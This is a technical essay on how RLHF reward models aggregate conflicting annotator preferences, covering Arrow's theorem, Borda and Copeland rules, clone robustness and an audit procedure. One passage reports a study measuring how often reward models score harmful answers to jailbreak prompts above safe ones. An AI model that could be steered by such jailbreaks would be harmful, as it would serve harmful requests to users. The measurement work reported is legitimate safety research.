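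The share of response triples on which human annotators' majority preferences form a cycle seems unknown. A developer could estimate it by having one panel judge all three pairs in each of a sample of triples. The panel would need to repeat its judgments to separate real cycles from noise, because an odd-sized panel that guessed on every pair would produce cycles a quarter of the time.

### Other ways out and their prices

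A developer who wants to keep independence can instead restrict the preferences the rule has to handle. Preferences are single-peaked if the responses can be placed on a line so that each annotator has a favourite point and likes responses less the further they lie from it in either direction. With an odd number of annotators, single-peaked preferences never produce majority cycles. The five annotators fit the line B, A, C, which runs from taking a side to saying nothing. As a quick test, any three responses must include one that nobody ranks last of the three, and here nobody ranks A last. Cycles can return if some annotators don't fit the line. Annotators who disagree about length, format and refusals at once, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' data, probably won't fit a single line.

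Another option is to give up the complete ranking. The rule could rank one response above another only when every annotator agrees, which puts A above C and leaves B unranked against both. This meets the other conditions, but it gives every annotator a veto, and someone still has to decide how the model should respond about rent control.

Randomization avoids a fixed winner. The simplest version picks an annotator at random and follows that person's preferences, which yields B 60% of the time and A 40%. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that if each person's utility is a weighted sum of a fixed set of features, this method respects unanimity and gives nobody a reason to misreport. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, when three or more responses can win and preferences are unrestricted, the only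 non-random rules that give nobody a reason to misreport are dictatorships. The paper also shows that a single model can reproduce the lottery's average effect on each person's welfare, at least in the limit.

The drawback is that the lottery does not account for compromises. With the two sets of utilities given earlier for the five annotators, its average utility is 0.74 in both cases, while the better response averages 0.94 in the first and 0.92 in the second. The lottery does avoid the worst outcomes, which are 0.60 from always choosing B in the first case and 0.46 from always choosing A in the second. Other lotteries weight responses by how they fare in head-to-head comparisons.

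Measuring the intensity of preferences also works, because C has no effect on the average utilities of A and B. But the utilities must be comparable between people. If the developer rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 over the responses on offer, removing C can again change whether A or B ranks higher. In the first set of utilities, A leads B by 0.94 to 0.60 with C present but trails by 0.40 to 0.60 once C is removed.

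Finally, the developer can train a separate model for each group. The two would get A and the three would get B, so everyone would have their favourite. This works best for private uses, as do the separate systems that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose. Even then, people may object to what a model tells someone else, as in the case of Ana and Ben.

### When the rule has only a sample

Arrow assumed that the rule receives everyone's full ranking. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) studies rules that receive only a random sample, in which each data point is one person's ranking of the outcomes on one issue. In training, an issue would be a prompt, and the outcomes would be the possible responses. The rule must return a ranking for every issue, including those that nobody in the sample judged.

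Qiu restates unanimity and independence as conditions that must hold with a probability that approaches one exponentially fast as the sample grows. He also requires the rule to converge on one order for any pair on which the population is not evenly split. Non-dictatorship holds automatically because the rule treats people as interchangeable. No rule meets all these conditions when issues have three or more outcomes and the rule may return any combination of rankings.

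The proof divides the population into an odd number of equal blocks, with identical preferences inside each block. No pair of alternatives can tie, so the rule's rankings must converge as the sample grows, and the blocks correspond to the voters in Arrow's theorem. The theorem would require one block to be a dictator, but the rule treats blocks of equal size alike, so collecting more labels does not solve the problem.

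The fairness conditions are easier to satisfy when an issue has only two outcomes, because independence has no third outcome to exclude. With enough data, majority voting on these issues comes close to the best achievable agreement with the population. Halving the permitted error requires roughly four times as many labels, and more flexible models also require more labels.

A real model can't produce every combination of rankings, because its architecture and earlier training make some of its answers depend on others. Qiu calls the order "a above b" privileged if, whenever the model could rank b above a, it could also swap those two and leave everything else unchanged. The impossibility remains if, on some issue, privileged orders form a loop through three or more outcomes. For every pattern of privileged orders without such a loop, Qiu constructs at least one set of possible models for which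 some rule meets the conditions. He leaves open whether such a rule exists for every set without a loop.

This escape comes partly from weaker conditions, since independence and convergence now cover only pairs whose order is privileged in both directions. Suppose that, because of earlier safety training, a model can always move a refusal above a one-sided answer but can't always do the reverse. Then a rule can meet Qiu's conditions while ignoring annotators' judgments about that pair, unless the annotators are unanimous.

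## Finding the voting rule a reward model already applies

A developer who pools comparisons and fits one score per response is running a vote, intentionally or not. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes loss functions as implicit aggregation rules. The Bradley–Terry loss provably applies Borda's rule, at least under idealised conditions.

### Why the rewards follow Borda scores

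Fix one prompt. Let D(z) be the probability that response z turns up in a comparison, and suppose the developer draws both members of each pair independently from D. Raising r(y) a little changes the loss on the pair y, z at the rate

σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)

which is the model's predicted win rate for y minus the real one. At the best fit, no small change to any single score can lower the total loss, so these differences must average to zero for every response:

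Σ D(z) × σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ D(z) × P(y ≻ z), summed over all z

The left side is the win rate the model predicts for y against a random rival, and the right side is y's Borda score. (A response drawn against itself counts as a tie on both sides.) Replacing r(y) on the left with a variable t gives a strictly increasing function of t, which is the same for every response. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward.

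Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. All of them assumed that the Bradley–Terry model had generated the results. *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) drops that assumption, and its version is the closest to the one above. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) brought the result to RLHF.

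The proof assumes unlimited data, so that the shares P are known exactly, and a score for each response that can be set independently. Real reward models compute scores from shared parameters. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) point out in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a reward that is linear in fixed features cannot reproduce Borda's rule in general, and can even rank one response above another that every annotator prefers. The proof also assumes that a best fit exists, which fails if one response wins all its comparisons, because its score can then grow without limit. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on large scores, which leaves the Borda ranking unchanged.

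### The fit for the five annotators

With all three pairs equally common, the balanced answer (A) has a Borda score of 0.7, the one-sided answer (B) 0.6 and the refusal (C) 0.2. The best-fitting scores put A 0.31 above B and 1.55 above C. They misstate every pair:

| Pair | Annotators | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 40% | 58% |
| A over C | 100% | 82% |
| B over C | 60% | 78% |

A's predicted win rates average 70%, as the equation requires, but the prediction is too high against B and too low against C. A has a single score for both comparisons, so its unanimous wins over C also raise its predicted win rate against B. Training at λ = 0.1 turned the resulting lead over B into odds of about 21 to 1.

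Collecting more labels would not remove the misfit in the table. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when no set of scores fits the data, training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the real shares in KL divergence, averaged over pairs in proportion to how often each pair appears in the data. A developer can check for a misfit by multiplying odds. The odds of A over B are 2 to 3 and those of B over C are 3 to 2, which multiply to 1. A Bradley–Terry model would therefore need A and C to be tied, but all five annotators prefer A to C.

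Pukdee and colleagues also find that the model fits exactly when the winning and losing responses to a prompt are drawn independently. A developer can arrange this by taking every winner from a strong generator and every loser from a weak one. A response's fitted score is then the log of the ratio between its probability under the strong generator and its probability under the weak one. These data contain no votes, so a good fit is not evidence that a reward model represents anyone.

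### How the sampling of pairs changes the winner

Against a refusal, A does better than B by 40 points (100% versus 60%). Against anything else, A does worse by 10 points. If p is the share of draws from D that are refusals, A has the higher score only when 0.4p > 0.1(1 − p). This means refusals must make up more than a fifth of draws, regardless of how the remaining draws divide between A and B.

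Developers often sample pairs from the model they are about to train, so p depends on how often that model gives each response. Suppose it gives A, B and C a third of the time each. The developer fits the reward, trains with λ = 1, and gets a policy that gives A 51% of the time, B 38% and C 11%. If the developer draws the next round of pairs from this policy, refusals make up less than a fifth of responses, and the new reward model ranks B first instead of A, even though the five annotators and their views haven't changed.

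Choosing which pairs to label has a similar effect. In the example, B wins if each of the two 60–40 pairs gets more than three times as many labels as the unanimous pair. Concentrating labels on contested pairs to save money can therefore switch the outcome from the Borda winner to the majority's choice.

When a developer picks pairs this way, win rates also become an unreliable guide to the reward. Suppose the data has 10 comparisons of A with B, 4 of A with C and 20 of B with C, with wins split in the annotators' true proportions. A wins 57% of its comparisons and B wins 60%, but the fitted score for A is still about 0.10 higher because the fit accounts for B having faced the weaker opponent, C, more often. Each response's fitted average win rate still matches its observed one, but comparing these averages no longer reliably ranks the responses, since A and B face different mixes of opponents.

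### Majority labels and single labels

Some developers collect several labels per pair and keep only the majority label, which Halpern and colleagues list as common practice in prominent deployments. Every share becomes 0% or 100%, and a response's Borda score is then the fraction of rivals it beats by majority, which is the Copeland rule. B beats two rivals, A beats one and C beats none, so B wins. A pair split 51–49 then has the same effect on training as one split 99–1.

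Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that ordinary RLHF often gets the same benefit unintentionally. Because labels cost money, most pairs receive only one, so the share of labels favoring either response is also 0% or 100%. They prove that in this case the reward model gives the highest score to the Condorcet winner if there is one, which they offer as an explanation for why RLHF works well despite failing so many voting conditions.

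The theorem is about the Condorcet winner in the recorded labels, which may differ from the population's. Suppose a different random annotator labels each of the three pairs. B then beats both rivals in the recorded data 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), A beats both 40% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the other 24%. So A is slightly more likely than B to be the recorded winner, even though B is the population's Condorcet winner.

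A real reward model also has to generalise. If it is trained on thousands of prompts about disputed policies, with one label per pair and no annotator identities, it will learn something close to the average shares of 40%, 100% and 60%, which again gives the Borda rule. Xiao and colleagues' explanation therefore seems doubtful for contested questions, although their advice to take majority votes when several labels are available does implement the Copeland rule.

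Xiao and colleagues also propose judging a reward model by the distribution its scores imply, since a language model produces many answers rather than one winner. With two responses, that distribution matches the annotators' split. With more responses, they want it to be an average of the distributions for each group whose preferences fit a Bradley–Terry model, weighted by group size. RLHF fails this test. For the five annotators, the weighted average would be 60% for B and 40% for A, but the fitted scores imply 51% for A, 38% for B and 11% for a refusal nobody ranks first.

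### DPO and GRPO

DPO minimises the same loss, so it applies the same rule, but the ranking appears in how much each response's probability changes relative to the reference policy. Halpern and colleagues note that the probability of the response with the higher Borda score grows by the larger factor. That response can still end up less probable than the other if the reference policy rarely produced it.

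Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek used for its R1-Zero model, changes the policy step. The developer samples a group of responses to a prompt, scores them, subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that the result combines preferences differently from the exponential formula for RLHF, partly because of this rescaling and partly because GRPO's penalty in effect measures KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference policy to the new one. In groups of two, only which response scored higher matters, not by how much.

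The difference can be large. Suppose A and B are the only options, the reference policy makes them equally likely, A's fitted score is 0.31 higher, and λ = 1. Ordinary RLHF would give A 58% of the time. GRPO with large groups settles at about 85%, and would do the same if the gap were 3, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the gap's size. GRPO doesn't change which of the two the reward model favours.

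### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects labels but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator was, the instructions they were following, and ordinary inconsistency. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Training on customers' comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but hurts poorer students badly.

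The Borda result explains how this happens. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a Borda score is an average of percentiles. The score of a response y is the share of responses that each person values less than y, averaged over people. Each person can contribute at most 100%, whether they are a student who desperately needs the information or someone with a mild preference for a favourite response. This does no harm if hidden context acts like independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution for every response, because the rewards then rank responses by average utility.

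One test of the theory used artificial data in which each response is a number *a* between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, a response is worth *a* to everyone. From 0.8 upward, it is worth 2*a* to half the population and nothing to the other half. The average utility of every response is therefore *a*, and the response at 1 is the best. But its Borda score is 0.55, the same as the response at 0.45. Standard training produced utilities that closely matched the Borda scores and differed from the average utilities.

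Their proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a spread of possible scores instead of one. One version learns a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response and predicts that a beats b with probability

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version learns a probability for each of several fixed score levels. A wide spread is meant to flag responses that hidden context affects.

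The main experiment used HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset. For half of it, annotators chose the more helpful and honest response, and for the other half the more harmless one. A reward model trained on both halves isn't given the instruction behind each choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often the model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. They also measured how often the models agreed with annotators on which of two ordinary answers was more helpful. The "cautious" rows show results when responses are ranked by the 1st percentile of their score distributions.

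| Reward model | Labels used | Prefers harmful answer | Helpfulness agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Score levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Score levels, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

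The reward model trained on both kinds of label preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time, against 3.7% for the one trained on harmlessness labels alone. Both versions that learned a spread of scores did worse than the standard model until the cautious ranking was applied. That ranking is a different voting rule, which comes close to giving a veto to whoever likes a response least. Among the five annotators, it would tend to favour A, which nobody ranks last. Nobody trained a chatbot on these scores, so the drop from 25.1% to 13.4% is promising but doesn't show that a chatbot would be easier to protect from jailbreaks.

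The method did detect the mixing of helpfulness and harmlessness labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues computed r², the share of variation in scores that comes from the responses themselves rather than from hidden context. In the mean-and-deviation version, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness labels, 0.77 for harmlessness labels and 0.53 for both together. In the score-level version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because the two versions give different values for the same data, r² is useful for comparing datasets under one version but means little on its own.

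### An audit of an existing pipeline

Someone with access to the data and the models can find out which rule is in force without retraining the language model.

1. Record what enters the loss: every label, the majority's verdict, or one label per pair. Note what happens to ties.
2. Find out which models generated the pairs, and estimate how often each kind of response appears, such as balanced answers, one-sided answers and refusals.
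3. Pick prompts where people are likely to disagree, with three or four responses each, and have about 100 people judge every pair. That measures a share near 50% to within about 10 points. Compute the majority winner, and the Borda winner using the frequencies from step 2. If the developer did not draw pairs independently, fit free scores to the real pair counts instead.
4. Score the same responses with the reward model, and look only at prompts where the two winners differ. If the reward model usually ranks the Borda winner first, the pipeline is applying Borda's rule. If it often ranks neither first, the likelier culprit is how it generalises, for instance a liking for long answers.
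5. Refit the free scores with refusals half as common and then twice as common. If the winner changes, the sampling scheme is part of the voting rule, and the developer should document it as such.
6. Compare each response's probability under the trained policy with its probability under the reference policy. For DPO this ratio is the only reward there is. For RLHF and GRPO it reveals how far training turned a narrow lead into near-uniform behaviour.

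## Testing the rule for unanimity, majority and duplicates

A reward model that fits a separate score for each response never reverses a unanimous preference, because a response that everyone prefers to another also has the higher Borda score. A model with shared parameters can reverse one, and it still has the weaknesses of Borda's rule. A developer can test for both problems with pairs on which everyone agrees, pairs with a clear majority, and near-copies of the same response.

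### Pairs on which everyone agrees

Most of the theory concerns a simplified reward model. A language model turns each response into a list of numbers, its feature vector φ(y), and the reward is a weighted sum of these features, r(y) = θ · φ(y). Training adjusts only the weights θ. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Luise Ge and colleagues named this setting linear social choice. In it, each annotator ranks responses by their own weighted sum of the features, and the combined ranking must also come from a weighted sum. Halpern and colleagues describe the model as a convenient special case, since developers often train the features as well.

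The reversal of unanimous preferences that Ge and colleagues found affects a broad family of convex losses, not only the Bradley–Terry loss. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show the cause with a single annotator whose weights are (ε, 1), for a small ε. The three responses have features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−δ, δ), with δ much smaller than ε, and θ must have length 1. The annotator ranks the first response highest, then the third, then the second. The three comparisons add these terms to the loss:

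- First over second: log(1 + exp(−θ₁))
- First over third: log(1 + exp(−((1 + δ)θ₁ − δθ₂)))
- Third over second: log(1 + exp(−δ(θ₂ − θ₁)))

The last term stays close to log 2 whatever θ is, because δ is tiny. The other two shrink as θ₁ grows, so the best θ is close to (1, 0). That gives the second response a reward of 0 and the third a reward of about −δ, even though the annotator prefers the third. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the best fit has a total loss of 1.32, while any θ that orders all three responses correctly has a loss of at least 1.49.

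When the length of θ is fixed, comparisons between very different responses largely determine its direction. Disagreement among annotators has the same effect without an explicit limit, because a large reward gap on a disputed pair increases the loss whichever response gets the higher reward. For example, suppose three responses are at (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), the positions in Ge and colleagues' proof. If two annotators value a response at the sum of its features and a third values it at minus the first feature, they split two to one on every pair. A fourth response is then added at (−0.001, 0.0015), and all three annotators prefer it to the one at (0, 0). Fitting all the comparisons gives θ ≈ (0.35, 0.17), which assigns the new response a lower reward than the one at (0, 0).

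An error between two almost identical responses can matter because a linear reward ranks two responses by the direction of the difference between them. It therefore makes the same mistake for a response at (−1, 1.5), which is very different from the one at (0, 0).

Unanimity can still fail when rewards are more flexible. Hollender and Kraiczy proved this for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output the larger of their input and zero. The neural network result holds for any fixed width of two or more, with suitable limits on the size of the parameters. In both cases, three annotators and two features are enough for unanimity to fail.

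Changing the data helps, at least for linear rewards. Hollender and Kraiczy show that if the differences between compared responses have equal length and point evenly in all directions, the fitted reward respects every unanimous preference, even on pairs nobody labelled, provided at least two annotators have different weights. With such data, for a θ of given length, each annotator's loss depends only on the angle between θ and that annotator's weights. If θ misranks a direction that everyone likes, turning θ toward that direction brings it closer to every annotator's weights, so their losses all fall.

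Unanimity can fail when the directions of the differences are spread evenly but their lengths are unequal. The developer can easily make the lengths equal by dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss. Spreading the directions evenly is harder. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest detecting an imbalance with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. The developer can then correct the imbalance by reweighting comparisons or collecting new ones. However, rescaling a feature changes which datasets count as even, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open whether an embedding offers any natural standard for evenness.

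To test a trained reward model, the developer can set aside pairs that a panel judged unanimously and count how many the model ranks the other way. Small panels need a second round of judgments, since five people guessing at random all agree about 6% of the time. Large panels are rarely unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore treat written principles as the voters. If one response is more helpful, more honest and more harmless than another, there is no obvious reason for a reward model to prefer the other.

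### Pairs with a majority

Majority consistency is a stricter condition. It requires the reward model to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the model can produce it. The five annotators' majority order is the one-sided answer (B), the balanced answer (A), then the refusal (C). Free scores put A first, so Borda's rule fails this test even without shared parameters.

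Hollender and Kraiczy also prove that even coverage of directions doesn't fix this, though they doubt that it needs fixing. Suppose a share p of annotators has one set of weights and everyone else has another. Majority consistency requires the reward to jump from the second set to the first as p passes 50%, but a developer might prefer a reward that shifts gradually. The case for majority consistency is stronger if the developer has decided that majorities should settle disputes than if the aim is a compromise.

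Either the voting rule or the limits of the reward model can reverse a majority pair, and a count of reversed pairs includes both kinds. To separate them, the developer can refit the same comparisons with free scores, which removes the reversals caused by the reward model's limits and leaves those caused by the voting rule.

Replacing each pair's labels with the majority's choice satisfies majority consistency for linear rewards, but Ge and colleagues proved that every linear rule that uses only these majority choices can violate unanimity. When no linear reward can match all the majority choices, such a rule has to reverse some of them, and it has no information about which ones were unanimous.

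The proposed remedy, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it takes the response with the most majority wins among those that some linear reward could put there while keeping the places already filled and respecting every unanimous preference. The rule satisfies unanimity and majority consistency, puts a response first if most annotators do, and keeps the winner first if an annotator moves it up. It requires only the unanimous pairs and the direction of each majority, which a developer could estimate by sampling.

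It also assumes that every annotator's ranking comes from a weighted sum of the features. Suppose the only feature is length, and everyone prefers a medium answer to both a short and a long one. A linear reward can favour longer or shorter answers, but it can't rank the medium one first, so the rule can't fill even the first place in its ranking.

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop this assumption by giving each response its own adjustment, called slack, on top of the linear reward. Their program first removes enough majority preferences to break any cycles, but keeps all unanimous ones. It then finds the smallest total slack needed to satisfy the remaining preferences by a fixed margin. In the length example, the medium answer needs slack equal to the margin, and the other two need none. They also report that Ge and colleagues'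 proof of the unanimity failure contains an incorrect parameter vector, which can be corrected without changing the result.

A solution always exists, and the amount of slack indicates how far the preferences are from any that a linear reward can express. But each slack value applies to a particular response and can't score a new one, so training can use only the linear part. In the length example, the linear part is zero, so it can't rank the responses. A second version therefore adds a penalty for pairs that the linear part gets wrong.

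Nasipuri and colleagues tested both on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for groups of people who disagree. Five people had ranked four statements on each topic. Each trial used 500 topics, with every statement represented by 768 features from a fixed text encoder. The table shows the share of preferences that the linear part reversed.

| Method | All pairs | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs |
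|---|---|---|---|
| Linear reward, Bradley–Terry loss | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Smallest slack | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Slack plus a charge for errors | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |

Violations fell from 17.51% to 1.39%, a relative drop of 92%. The paper describes the improvement as 16.12%, but that is the drop in percentage points.

These figures measure agreement with the observed comparisons, and the winning method comes close to minimising disagreement with them. With 768 weights and at most 3,000 pairs, a good fit is not surprising. Accuracy on new topics would be much more informative, since a reward model has to score responses nobody has ranked. Some of the reversals by the Bradley–Terry reward may be 3–2 splits that Borda's rule reverses by design. The figure for unanimous pairs is harder to justify, although it is fairly low at about one in 45.

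### Near-copies of a response

Suppose the developer samples a second one-sided answer, almost identical to B, and all five annotators rank it just below B. B's Borda count rises from 6 to 11 and A's from 7 to 9, so B now beats A even though no annotator has changed how they rank the two. B gains five wins over its copy, while A gains only two because three annotators rank both B and the copy above A.

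If annotators instead split evenly between near-copies, it takes more copies to push refusals below a fifth of responses, the share A needs to stay ahead. Two extra copies of B produce a tie, and a third puts B ahead.

Language models often produce such copies because most samples for a prompt are variations on a few answers. A developer can merge exact duplicates, but that merging will miss paraphrases. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, point out that someone could also add near-copies deliberately, much as a company might enter several similar models on a leaderboard.

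They turn the voting theorists' condition of independence of clones into one for reward models. Fix a measure of distance between responses. A method is robust to approximate clones if, for any tolerance t, however small, there is some distance within which adding a copy y′ of a response y has only these effects:

|r_new(y) − r_new(y′)| ≤ t, and |r_new(z) − r_old(z)| ≤ t for every earlier response z

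So the copy gets almost the same reward as the original, and no other reward moves much. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard Bradley–Terry fit, with a small penalty on large scores, fails this condition. Their replacement gives each response a weight w(y), the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to y than to any other sampled response. It then minimises

−Σ w(y) w(y′) P(y ≻ y′) log σ(r(y) − r(y′)) + (μ/2) Σ w(y) r(y)²

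where the first sum runs over all ordered pairs and μ sets the size of the penalty. A copy takes its weight from its neighbour, so together they count about as much as one response did before.

This method is robust as long as preferences change smoothly with distance, meaning that annotators split almost evenly between a response and a very close copy. The 11–9 example breaks that assumption. If A, B and C start with equal weights and B then shares its third with the copy, B still wins, with a weighted score of 0.65 to A's 0.63, because always beating its copy raises its score. If annotators split evenly between B and the copy, B scores 0.57 and A scores 0.63, the same as before the copy was added.

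The choice of distance matters even more. In the weighted loss, w does what sampling frequency does in the ordinary loss. A therefore wins only if refusals take up more than a fifth of the response space, and that share depends on how the text encoder arranges responses and where the developer draws the boundary of the space. The encoder might place answers recommending 50 mg and 500 mg of a drug so close together that they count as copies, although the difference could be fatal, and place a paraphrase in another language far from the original. Halpern and colleagues make the same point more generally when they say that the method replaces the task of finding duplicates with that of deciding which responses count as close.

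Procaccia and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which language models wrote answers to one prompt and then acted as annotators. The researchers trained neural-network reward models with and without extra near-copies in the data. The copies changed the standard model's rewards significantly more than the weighted model's. Because the experiment used only one prompt and simulated annotators, it shows that the method can work but gives little evidence of how much it would help in a real pipeline.

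A developer can run a similar check without changing the loss. For each prompt in a sample of contested prompts, the developer generates several paraphrases of one response and has people compare them with the other responses. The developer then refits the reward model and measures how much the rewards of the original responses change.

Adding a copy of a response can change the result under Copeland's rule too. In a cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each response has one win. If a copy of A is added that loses narrowly to A, beats B and loses to C, then A and C have two wins each while B still has one.

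### Losses built for other voting rules

An and colleagues propose changing the rule by changing the loss, so that ordinary gradient training can still be used. Let Δ be the reward gap between two responses, and let t be +1 if the annotator preferred the first and −1 otherwise. They offer two losses:

- Soft Kemeny: σ(−tΔ/τ)
- Soft Copeland: −t × tanh(k(σ(Δ/τ) − ½)) + (μ/2)Δ²

The temperature τ and the constant k control how abruptly the loss changes around Δ = 0. The Bradley–Terry loss keeps growing as a reward model becomes more confidently wrong, so one badly misjudged pair can outweigh several others. In the Soft Kemeny loss, each contradicted label adds at most 1 to the total. When τ is small, the total is close to the number of labels the ranking contradicts, which is what the Kemeny rule minimises. For the five annotators, the Kemeny ranking is B, A, C, which is also the most likely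 true ranking under Young's model.

Soft Copeland is less convincing. An and colleagues prove that the fitted gap favours the majority's choice for a single pair, but this does not carry over to several responses that share scores. With τ = 1 and k = 4, fitting the five annotators' three pairs puts B well ahead of A when μ = 0.01, but A slightly ahead when μ = 1. As μ grows further, the rewards become proportional to Borda scores. A developer who raised μ to stabilise training would therefore change the winner unintentionally. With a tiny μ and a large k, the loss comes close to counting contradicted labels, which is again Kemeny's rule. Fitting the ordinary loss to majority labels is a simpler way to get Copeland's rule.

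Shared parameters weaken the guarantees here too. An and colleagues list unanimity as a property of Soft Kemeny, but Ge and colleagues found that the Kemeny rule can violate unanimity when the ranking must come from a linear reward. The claims for these losses also apply to the best possible fit, which gradient training may not find, and the experiments use synthetic data. An and Du suggest adding losses together to combine their properties, for example giving up some agreement with majorities for smoother training. The μ example is a reason to test such a mixture on a small profile before training with it.

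### Whether the worst cases matter for large networks

The unanimity theorems start with a fixed reward model and construct data on which it fails. A developer instead has a fixed dataset and chooses how large a network to train. Hollender and Kraiczy's construction for a network with d hidden units needs roughly 1.5 × d³ responses, with every pair compared. That is 27 responses for two units and about 1.5 billion for a thousand. Smaller counterexamples may exist, and they conjecture that the failure extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Even if proved, the conjecture would not show that ordinary data cause the failure.

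A network large enough to score each training response separately behaves like one with free scores, so it should respect unanimity on the pairs it has seen, but it may not on new pairs. The linear reward's 2.24% rate of reversed unanimous pairs was measured on human rankings, though with a far simpler model than developers use.

A larger representation helps much less with the other two failures, because free scores have them too. Dong and colleagues give an example of why more features may not help. Three responses form a cycle, and a representation with one feature can't tell two of them apart, so it forces a tie. A second feature separates them and exposes the cycle. On real preference data, they found that the total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. They also show that training the features and the reward together is not guaranteed to find that number.

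For a large reward model, tests on majority pairs and near-copies seem more likely to find a problem than tests on unanimous pairs. Unanimous pairs are still worth including because their results are easy to interpret. Reversing a 3–2 majority may be a reasonable compromise, but if the reward model reverses a preference that everyone on the panel expressed twice, the developer can't justify that with any voting rule they might have chosen.

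## Estimating the welfare lost when labels omit intensity

Rankings leave out intensity, so both of these sets of utilities fit the five annotators' rankings of the balanced answer (A), the one-sided answer (B) and the refusal (C):

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, each of the two | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Case 1, each of the three | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| **Case 1, average** | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
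| Case 2, each of the two | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Case 2, each of the three | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Case 2, average** | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.22 |

A is nearly twice as good as B on average in the first case, and B is more than twice as good as A in the second. A rule that always picks the same option is therefore badly wrong in one of the two cases.

### Comparing one person's gain with another's loss

In case 1, switching from B to A raises utility by 1 for each of the two people who gain and lowers it by 0.1 for each of the three who lose. To call this an improvement, the developer has to claim that each gain is more than one and a half times as large as each loss. Observing people's choices can't prove that, because choices don't determine the zero or the unit of a person's utility scale. If someone's utilities all doubled, or all rose by the same amount, they would still make the same choices,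 even between gambles.

Amartya Sen's 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* classified rules for combining preferences by which comparisons of utility between people they need. Majority voting and Borda's rule need none, because they use only each person's ranking. Ranking responses by average utility requires comparing gains and losses across people but not levels, since adding 10 to all of one person's utilities raises every response's average equally. Ranking them by the utility of the worst-off person requires comparing levels but not gains and losses.

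Sen also proved that Arrow's theorem still applies when intensity is measured within each person but cannot be compared between people. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers (1977), in which average utility emerges as a criterion once such comparisons are possible.

A common shortcut is to rescale each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1. In case 1, A still leads, but only by 0.70 to 0.60, and, as before, removing C would put B ahead. With two responses, rescaling always turns average utility into majority voting, because each person gives 1 to their favourite and 0 to the other.

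Rescaling is a value judgment about how much each person's interests should count, because it gives someone with little at stake the same influence as someone with a great deal at stake. That may be a good principle, since it treats people equally and gives nobody extra weight for overstating how much they care. Other normalizations, such as making each person's utilities add up to 1, weight people's interests differently.

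### What noisy choices reveal

So far the five annotators have always chosen their favourite. Under the Bradley–Terry model they sometimes choose the other option, and they do so more often when they care less about the difference. With sharpness β = 5, someone who values A at 1 and B at 0 chooses A 99.3% of the time, while someone who values B only 0.1 above A chooses B 62% of the time.

These slips make the pooled labels differ between the two cases. In case 1, 62% of the labels are for A, because the three annotators who prefer B are nearly indifferent and often choose A. In case 2, 74% are for B. If annotators never slipped, 60% would be for B in both cases.

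Using noise this way also involves an interpersonal comparison. By assuming the same β for everyone, the developer treats two equally consistent annotators as caring equally. A careful person with mild preferences can then appear to care more than a distracted person with strong ones.

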